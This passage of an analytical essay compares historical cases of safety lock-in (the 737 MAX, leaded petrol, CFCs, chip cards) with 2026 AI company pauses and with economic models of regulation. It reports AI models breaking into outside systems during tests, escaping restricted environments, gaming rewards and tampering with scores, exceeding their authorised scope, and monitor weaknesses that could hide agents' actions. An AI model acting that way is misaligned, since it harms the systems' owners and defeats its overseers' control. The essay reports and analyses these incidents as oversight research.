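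Regulators grounded the MAX after the Ethiopian crash. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, and that November the FAA let the aircraft fly again with software that compares both sensors. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. The money at stake in the training promise looks small by comparison, and any payments to Southwest would only have moved money from one company to another.

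The single-sensor MAX passes the first two tests. The evidence is mixed on the third, which is whether the people who could order the switch knew its value. People at Boeing had a serious warning, but the FAA did not have the test result. The case is weakest on persistence, because airlines flew this version for less than two years before the grounding, although Boeing had passed up chances to change it since at least 2012. The MAX is good evidence that revenue can determine a safety decision, but weaker evidence of lock-in.

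The larger configuration, in which Boeing keeps updating the 737 so that its pilots can move between versions, has lasted much longer. In December 2020 Congress required aircraft certified more than two years later to have a modern crew-alerting system. Two MAX versions missed the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress granted Boeing's request to exempt them, on condition that it made other safety improvements. Boeing argued that pilots who moved between MAX versions with different alerts might get confused. This argument served the company's interests but may also have been right, because when many aircraft already use an older design, keeping them uniform can be safer than putting a better design in only some of them. It is also uncertain whether a completely new aircraft would have been safer than the MAX, because new designs bring their own faults.

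### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl company to sell the additive. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but refiners would have needed far more of it, and nobody could patent ethanol itself. Refiners could also make better petrol without additives, at a higher cost.

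Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924. At a public conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded exhaust could poison people gradually. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline in 1926, though it asked for further research. The lead industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. The third test is therefore hard to apply, because people suspected the harm in 1925 but the firms that profited from lead strongly influenced how soon anyone could prove it.

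The move away from leaded petrol came through the car industry. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut exhaust pollution, and they chose to do so with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to sell it from July 1974. The agency also limited lead on health grounds, and Ethyl fought the limits in court until it lost on appeal in 1976.

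Old cars could still use leaded petrol, so its decline depended partly on drivers replacing them. In 1985 the EPA sped up the decline by ordering refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 by January 1986. Its analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), estimated the extra refining cost in 1986 at about $600 million. The estimated benefits were more than three times as large, even without counting the expected gains from lower blood pressure in adults. Refiners that cut lead early could sell their unused allowances to others, which reduced the cost. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

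*The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (James Pirkle and colleagues, 1994) reports that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in food cans, so the removal of lead from petrol doesn't account for the whole drop.

By 1985 leaded petrol in America met the first three tests, and the EPA then removed most of the remaining lead within a year. Lock-in is easier to demonstrate abroad. Innospec, a maker of the additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. In Iraq it used some of the money to make a rival additive fail a field test. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. By the 2000s, everyone with influence over the decision in such countries could have known that unleaded petrol worked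 and was worth its cost, yet the delay continued. This is probably the closest example here to lock-in in the strict sense, with interest-group entrenchment as one of the causes.

### Refrigerants

Midgley also invented freon, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals were nontoxic and inexpensive, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

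DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, helped pay for that research, and lobbied for a delay of two or three years. DuPont also warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

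In 1975, without waiting for the research, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other consumer brands followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then restricted most aerosol uses. This left the American industry with too many factories, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. The loss made DuPont's later decision easier. In terms of the earlier example of the invented vendor, the profit from keeping the old configuration had shrunk, which reduced D.

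Low profits alone didn't persuade DuPont to replace CFCs. Its scientists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. After new scientific reports cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, DuPont stopped funding research on alternatives. No customer would pay extra for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale.

Two things changed this in the mid-1980s. British scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the EPA was moving towards domestic limits. *Clean Air Warrior*, published by the environmental group NRDC, says that the agency formally found CFCs dangerous in 1980 and that NRDC sued when it failed to act. The settlement required the EPA to decide on domestic production by 1986. If the United States had acted alone, only American companies would have faced limits. NRDC is describing its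 own success, but Maxwell and Briscoe also count the threat of domestic regulation among the main causes.

DuPont supported international limits in September 1986, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute this largely to the prospects for substitutes. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. At five times the price, it could sell one fifth as much and still take in the same revenue. The substitutes also required complicated chemistry and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out. Buyers would hardly notice the higher price, because refrigerant makes up so little of what they pay for a refrigerator. In a hypothetical $600 refrigerator containing $2 worth of refrigerant, a tenfold price rise would add $18.

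DuPont could expect these profits only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve production by the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Its executives said they had based the decision on science alone. The evidence clearly affected the timing, but the company had been moving towards substitutes for two years. The original CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to *Ethics of Du Pont’s CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), so they can't support some people's suggestion that DuPont acted because its patents were running out.

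The treaty also improved the alternatives. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) disputes the common view that substitutes were readily available before the treaty. She compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. In the study's 2021 version, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group after countries signed the treaty, and scientific articles by 500 per cent. CFC production and use fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade. DuPont had identified candidates earlier, as Maxwell and Briscoe say, but identifying a promising molecule is much easier than producing thousands of tonnes of it safely.

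This makes CFCs an awkward case for the first test. In the early 1980s, many uses of CFCs had no workable alternative at a reasonable price, so keeping them wasn't lock-in by the strict definition. But alternatives were missing partly because nobody could make money by developing them, so a regulator who waited for a finished substitute might have waited for decades.

Parts of the transition hurt DuPont. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, the less damaging substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. DuPont had argued that even the possibility of such restrictions would discourage investment.

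### Payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each transaction. French banks had put chips on all their cards by the early 1990s, and international card networks soon agreed on a common standard. American shops and banks were still using stripes twenty years later.

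Banks and shops both had reasons to wait. Banks usually paid for purchases made with copied cards, but a chip was little use unless shops bought terminals that could read it. Shops had little reason to buy terminals, because the banks paid for most of the fraud and few American cards had chips. Estimates of the total cost of switching ranged from about $8 billion to $30 billion or more, with the retailers' trade association at the high end. American banks could also check most purchases by telephone line at low cost, which made magnetic stripes less risky than they had been in Europe.

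In 2011 Visa announced a change of liability for October 2015, and the other large networks followed. After that date, whichever side had failed to adopt chips would pay for purchases made with copied cards. The shop would pay if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only stripes, and the bank would go on paying if it had never issued a chip. This was a private rule, written into the networks' contracts. The theft of about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013 gave banks and shops another reason to adopt chips quickly.

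The Federal Reserve estimated in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) that fraud on purchases made in person fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016. Fraud on remote purchases, such as those made online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was also growing, but some thieves probably switched to remote purchases, which the chip did not protect.

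The second test is therefore hard to apply. If chips saved $2 billion a year after allowing for displaced fraud (an invented figure), they would recover their cost in four years on the low estimate and fifteen on the high one. Waiting until terminals were due for replacement may have been sensible if the high estimate is right. If the low one is right, the American delay looks like the coordination failure that Farrell and Saloner described, and announcing a date solved it much as their theory would suggest.

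The switch was also incomplete. The card networks gave petrol stations until 2017 to upgrade their pumps, then extended the deadline to 2020 and again to April 2021, because new pumps were expensive. Most American credit cards with chips required a signature instead of a PIN, which does little to stop someone using a stolen card. Walmart sued Visa in 2016 for the right to require PINs on debit cards. Visa generally earned more from debit purchases made with a signature, so it had a financial interest in the less secure method. In 2021 Mastercard said it would stop issuing cards with magnetic stripes by 2029.

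### What made incumbents give way

| Case | Early sign of danger or of a safer option | What forced the change | Could the old seller supply the replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | Rival designs in the 1950s | Nothing so far | Perhaps, after starting again |
| 737 MAX with single-sensor MCAS | Boeing's simulator test in 2012 | Grounding in 2019 | Yes |
| Leaded petrol in the US | Warnings in 1925 | EPA rules from 1973 | Refiners could, Ethyl could not |
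| CFCs | Molina and Rowland's paper in 1974 | Montreal Protocol in 1987 | Yes, at a higher price |
| Magnetic stripes in US shops | French chip cards by the early 1990s | Liability rule in 2015 | Yes |

All five cases are famous, which biases the comparison. Historians seldom write about firms that quietly replace a dangerous part, so well-known cases probably make switching look slower and more dramatic than it usually is. The bias can also work the other way, because the worst cases of lock-in may be ones nobody wrote about, where the harm was never traced or the alternative never developed. The starting dates aren't strictly comparable either, since a warning in 1925 was much weaker evidence than a simulator test. Several causes usually arose within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from five cases how much each contributed.

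These cases count against the idea that firms abandon a less safe technology once the evidence against it is strong enough. DuPont changed its policy before scientists had explained the ozone hole, and Ethyl was still in court after evidence against lead had accumulated for years. The Lion Air crash killed 189 people, but regulators didn't ground the MAX until a second one crashed. Evidence seems to have worked mainly by giving governments grounds to act and making customers nervous. It influenced aerosol brands directly, because they could switch cheaply and their customers could read the label.

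Making a party pay for harm helped only when that party could prevent it. American banks had paid for copied cards for years without solving the problem, because they couldn't install terminals in other people's shops. The 2015 rule put the loss on whichever side was delaying the change. Boeing could fix its own aircraft, and it did so once it couldn't sell any otherwise. American law did the opposite for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for an accident, which weakened one possible reason to look for a safer design. It is unclear whether a higher cap would have changed anyone's choice of reactor.

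The prospect of selling the substitute made incumbents fight much less hard. DuPont had a replacement to sell and eventually urged the EPA to move faster, while Ethyl, which depended on a single additive, sued. But DuPont had candidate substitutes for years before 1986 and shelved them because they couldn't compete with cheap CFCs. It needed a rule that also bound its competitors. In all three replacements, a government or card network with authority over the whole market changed how much the old technology would earn.

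The hypothetical AI vendor might be in DuPont's position if it could charge for temporary credentials, perhaps by selling the service that issues and records them. It would still lose customers to rivals that kept standing access unless everyone had to change at the same time.

A company that gains from one change may resist the next. The HFCs that replaced many CFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a newer group of refrigerants called HFOs. In May 2017 its chief executive met the head of the EPA to discuss them. According to The Intercept (2018), Chemours wanted the agency's help to promote HFOs and to hold off alternatives that were better for the environment.

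## What AI companies did when safety cost them revenue

In the cases where a safer technology replaced an older one, a government or a card network had changed how much the older one could earn. An AI company might also switch voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work for safety reasons in 2026, but stopping work is different from switching to a safer technology.

Suppose the invented vendor learns that an attacker has abused an agent's standing access. If it stops sales for two weeks and then sells the same agent again, that is a delay, which can leave the danger unchanged even if it is long and expensive. If it cancels next year's agent but keeps selling this year's, that is a withdrawal. It has switched only if it moves customers to a safer configuration, such as one with temporary credentials.

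### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

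Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. A duty to delay survives in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has the lead.
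- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs.

These commitments wouldn't require Anthropic to wait if it and two rivals were within months of each other and one rival had weak safeguards, because that situation fits neither description. The old pledge applied regardless of what rivals did, although Anthropic had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Waiting would probably cost the most in a close race.

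Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The first is that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The second is that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third is that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

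Anthropic is describing a coordination problem, in which it would accept a costly safeguard if its rivals did too. Its support for stricter laws fits this account. But a company that didn't want to lose revenue could say the same thing, and keeping the pledge never became expensive. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. It says the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals go ahead, had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

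The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. In its defence, the company had given advance warning. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by 26 May. Safety rules that a company writes for itself also don't always carry over from one version to the next, and this pledge lasted less than two and a half years.

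The revision did not stop any work. It did change a configuration, since a rule about how to develop AI counts as one, but Anthropic chose the weaker option on this point. The revision also added a requirement to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August under new security requirements. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, so the pause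 threatened future income more than current sales.

OpenAI also slowed work on a new model, Astra, on 7 August. Astra had not taken part in the July break-in, but the company thought it might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such a concern. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model. OpenAI released it 27 days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built it with more than 100,000 processors in the company's largest training run so far.

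Besides the delay, OpenAI changed the product. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company at first limits the most advanced security work to a small group of testers, and adds a monitor that can stop an agent whose actions look unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action, while a task that another company runs through the API stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. The invented vendor would lose money from this kind of safeguard.

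OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra itself is safer in at least one respect. The company gave models very hard tasks and tempted them to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

The cost of all this is mostly unknown. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of pausing. OpenAI's most useful figure is that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

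A continuing expense like that can exceed the cost of a pause. Suppose a new model would bring in $200 million of profit a month. Releasing it a month late costs at most $200 million, and less if customers buy later instead. A safeguard that reduces profit by 5 per cent costs $10 million a month, so after 20 months it will have cost more than the delay, provided later models keep it. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of how much profit a company gave up.

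The August changes did not prevent another failure. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this time OpenAI barred internet access.

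Outsiders can't fully confirm how good the new arrangements are. Later in October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in 2026 had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

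### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August with a new monitor in place, but some environments stayed closed pending review.

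Anthropic did not say what the pause cost. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day, but that model had probably finished training before the pause. Any lost revenue would come from delays to later models, and nobody outside the company can tell how long those delays will be.

The company had also interrupted its work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

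These measures came before the July incidents, so embarrassment over the incidents can't explain them. But the account comes from Anthropic, which published it when it had good reason to emphasise its earlier care. Some of the April work protected the company's models from theft, so it also served a commercial purpose.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that repairing the environments matters for safety. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model then attacked other systems and tampered with its own score. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several models Anthropic sells. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of the incidents. It also says human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty environments.

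Both companies also reduced standing access to their own systems, much the same change that the invented vendor resists making for its customers. This is consistent with firms switching most readily when they would suffer the harm themselves.

### The model OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was good at respecting such limits. That improvement apparently did not carry over reliably to GPT-6.1 Astra.

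OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the closest of the 2026 decisions to a withdrawal, although it would be a delay if OpenAI released a repaired version later. OpenAI gave up an upgrade, but customers did not lose a product they were already using. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol at about the same time, so it still had a new model to sell. How much revenue it lost depends on how many customers would have paid more for the shelved model, and there is no public data on that.

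| Decision | Time lost | What changed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy, February | None | Weaker duty to pause, more public reporting | Changed rule |
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training environments, April | About a month | New specification and review | Changed configuration |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Delay and changed configuration |
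| Anthropic's training pause, summer | Several weeks, longer for some environments | New monitor | Delay and changed configuration |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | 11 days | No internet access, repaired flaws | Delay and changed configuration |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release | No known replacement configuration | Withdrawal, unless released later |

The pauses in training led to changes in the controls around training. Both companies pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026), but both kept using reinforcement learning. The case fails the first test for lock-in because neither company has identified an alternative that is safer and similarly useful.

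### Two readings of the pauses

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's summer pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that a company should give itself enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that two weeks is enough if the new controls are ready by then. OpenAI announced its pause before the public knew that Anthropic had also paused, so it was apparently willing to risk losing ground to a rival. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

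The less favourable reading is that companies stop briefly after an embarrassing incident and keep whatever makes money. The training pauses of the summer and September all followed security failures, and both companies kept selling their existing products. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the two-week pause. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left. Axios was not sure that either company would give itself enough time in future. thezvi reported that after Anthropic's February revision, many people expected the company to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

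Both readings fit most of these events because the pauses probably cost the companies less than another serious incident would have. A company that cared only about profit might have paused for two weeks to avoid lawsuits and new laws. In the earlier formula, D may have been negative for these changes.

A more revealing case would be a safeguard that keeps costing a company sales after press coverage fades, while rivals sell products without it. Astra's monitor could become such a case. OpenAI says it will adjust the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which might make it more accurate or only weaker. Researchers could check by giving the agent the same harmless and unauthorised tasks every few months. The monitor would have improved if it stopped fewer harmless tasks and as many unauthorised ones as before, but if it stopped fewer of both, OpenAI would probably have traded some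 safety for convenience.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is under growing pressure to use the computing power it has agreed to buy. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies publish before they first sell shares to the public. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

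Anthropic tells investors that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, which might lead to incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation. It also warns that an incident at any leading AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, and that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). So Anthropic lists both unsafe products and the work of fixing them as threats to its profits. These warnings are weak evidence of what it expects, because companies must disclose potential risks and commonly list a great many, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

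Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. The company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on terms that run into 2029. The SpaceXAI payments alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. The New Republic puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts them at roughly $800 billion.

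Most of Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, depends on how much customers use its models, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. As with the hypothetical data centre owner who had lenders to repay, fixed costs make any safeguard that reduces use more expensive. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a month and spends $8 billion of it on computing, and a new approval step reduces use and revenue by 10 per cent. If the company could also cut its computing bill by 10 per cent, or $0.8 billion, its monthly profit would fall from $2 billion to $1.8 billion. If the bill is fixed, profit falls to $1 billion, a loss five times as large.

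If a company has already paid for chips under a fixed contract and they would otherwise sit idle, it costs little to use them for safeguards such as a second model that checks an agent's actions. If chips are scarce, running the checks leaves less capacity for paying customers. A company with spare capacity therefore has a reason to prefer this kind of monitoring to approval steps, even where approval would be safer.

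Anthropic could afford a fairly long pause. According to thezvi, it has $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the full SpaceXAI payments for more than three years, and its reported half-year loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from accounting for the rise in its own value. Anthropic would probably worry more about falling behind competitors than about running out of money.

Investors are also paying for growth. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that the company's reported target valuation of $2 trillion is roughly 31 times its annualised revenue in July. He advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its most capable models. thezvi reports that a special class of share leaves the founders largely in control, so new shareholders may have little power to remove a safeguard. But they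 can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

The founders have themselves limited what the company will do alone. According to thezvi, the filing commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but treats any broader slowdown as something the whole industry must do together. In its August post, Anthropic had likewise called for adopting, "as soon as possible", a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development.

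## When to act and with what instrument

A government that doesn't want to leave safety to voluntary pauses has to decide how early to step in. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Governments can control a technology while it is young, but at that stage they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

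Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a configuration will cause harm of 100. A government can restrict it now at a cost of 20, which prevents the harm. Or it can wait until the truth comes out. If the configuration proves harmful, switching then costs 10, but a switch is still possible only with probability q. Otherwise society suffers the full harm. On average, waiting costs

0.3 × [10q + 100(1 − q)] = 30 − 27q.

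Restricting now brings a certain loss of 20, so waiting to learn more is better only if q, the probability that the regulator can still act later, is above about 0.37. Entrenchment strengthens the case for restricting now because it lowers q. A regulator who expects vendors to block any later change does better not to wait.

The threshold depends on the other numbers too.

| Change to the example | Average cost of waiting | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
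|---|---|---|
| None | 30 − 27q | 0.37 |
| A fifth of the harm happens before the truth comes out | 30 − 21q | 0.48 |
| The harm is 200 | 60 − 57q | 0.70 |
| A late switch costs 60 | 30 − 12q | 0.83 |

If the chance of harm is 15 per cent, waiting is better for any value of q, because even doing nothing leads to an average loss of only 15.

Callander expects governments to become less able to reverse the adoption of AI as the industry grows. If this ability, q, starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 a year, the government should wait for evidence that will arrive in three years, when q is still 0.6, but not for evidence that will take six, when q is down to 0.3. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this timing problem to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when governments know least about it.

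Collingridge thought governments had options besides these two. He advised them to prefer technologies with a low *control cost*, the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, and to keep several options in use. Where nobody knows the control cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs. In the example, raising q from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the cost of waiting from 21.9 to 13.8. The government would otherwise restrict the configuration at a cost of 20, so it should be willing to pay up to 6.2 for the improvement. For AI agents, the government might require every new connector to accept temporary credentials, even if most customers keep using permanent ones. A later switch to temporary credentials would then break much less.

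Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could influence decisions about it. This is a serious gap when most of the harm falls on outsiders.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt a technology like AI, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many industries, each of which can adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the industries using it can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so in this model society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later.

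In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous at the start. If it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology can't give it up when that happens. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous is still about 8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

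In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so faster improvement means a worse disaster. Faster growth also means that a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total future benefit. The result reverses for industries where the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces. The example's timetable shouldn't be taken too literally, since the two technologies start out equally good and early adopters gain almost nothing.

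Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, if the industries that could do the most harm have the least to lose themselves. A single tax on all industries can't correct the order, but a tax that varies by industry can. As a share of what the industry produces with the new technology, that tax is

(chance of danger × yearly arrival rate × chance of being stuck × damage the firms don't bear) / (interest rate − growth rate).

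If a disaster would do damage worth three times an industry's annual output, and firms would bear a third of that damage, the tax starts at about 71 per cent of output, using the other numbers from the slower-growth example. If the chance of being stuck were 10 per cent instead of 50, the tax would start at about 14 per cent. The tax is proportional to that chance, so anything that makes the technology easier to abandon lowers the tax on using it.

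Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that regulators learn from use. They then learn little by waiting, and faster adoption can be better because it reveals harms sooner. Gans finds that the case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible.

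A small trial is a compromise between restricting the configuration now and letting everyone use it while the government waits. Suppose the government in the first example lets a tenth of customers use the configuration, and making everyone else wait costs 5. The trial limits any harm to 10, and switching afterwards is certain to be possible, at a cost of 10. The average cost is 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11, well below the 20 for restricting the configuration now. Waiting without a trial would cost less only if q were above about 0.70.

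This works only if the harm shows up in a small trial. An agent's tendency to leak files might show up, but the effects of a million companies dismissing the clerks who checked payments would not. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) points out that the opioid OxyContin passed its clinical trials and still caused an epidemic of addiction.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose making the choice in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow a system's release at once or confine it to a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial with limited use. After a trial, the regulator decides whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that this achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Lock-in could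 undermine the second stage. If testers already rely on a system and the regulator is unwilling to withdraw it, the trial only delays its release.

### Regulators who depend on firms for advice

Firms with money at stake hold much of the relevant knowledge, but the first example assumes that the truth comes out by itself. Callander and Li model a regulator who must approve or refuse a new technology without knowing how good it is, although the firms do know. An incumbent earns money from the current market, while several entrants earn nothing yet. If the regulator approves the technology, the firm with the best product takes the whole new market.

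An entrant will recommend a technology whenever it expects to win the new market, even if the technology would harm society, so the regulator learns nothing about quality from its advice. The incumbent has existing profits to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market and earn more than it does now. The regulator can therefore trust the incumbent's recommendation, but the incumbent will keep quiet about good technologies that would benefit a rival.

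If the regulator refuses new technologies by default, only the incumbent's recommendation can persuade her to approve one. With five firms equally likely to have the best product, she approves a new technology at most a fifth of the time, however good it is. More competitors make approval rarer, until competition is so strong that she starts approving by default. After that, her typical mistake is to let harmful products through.

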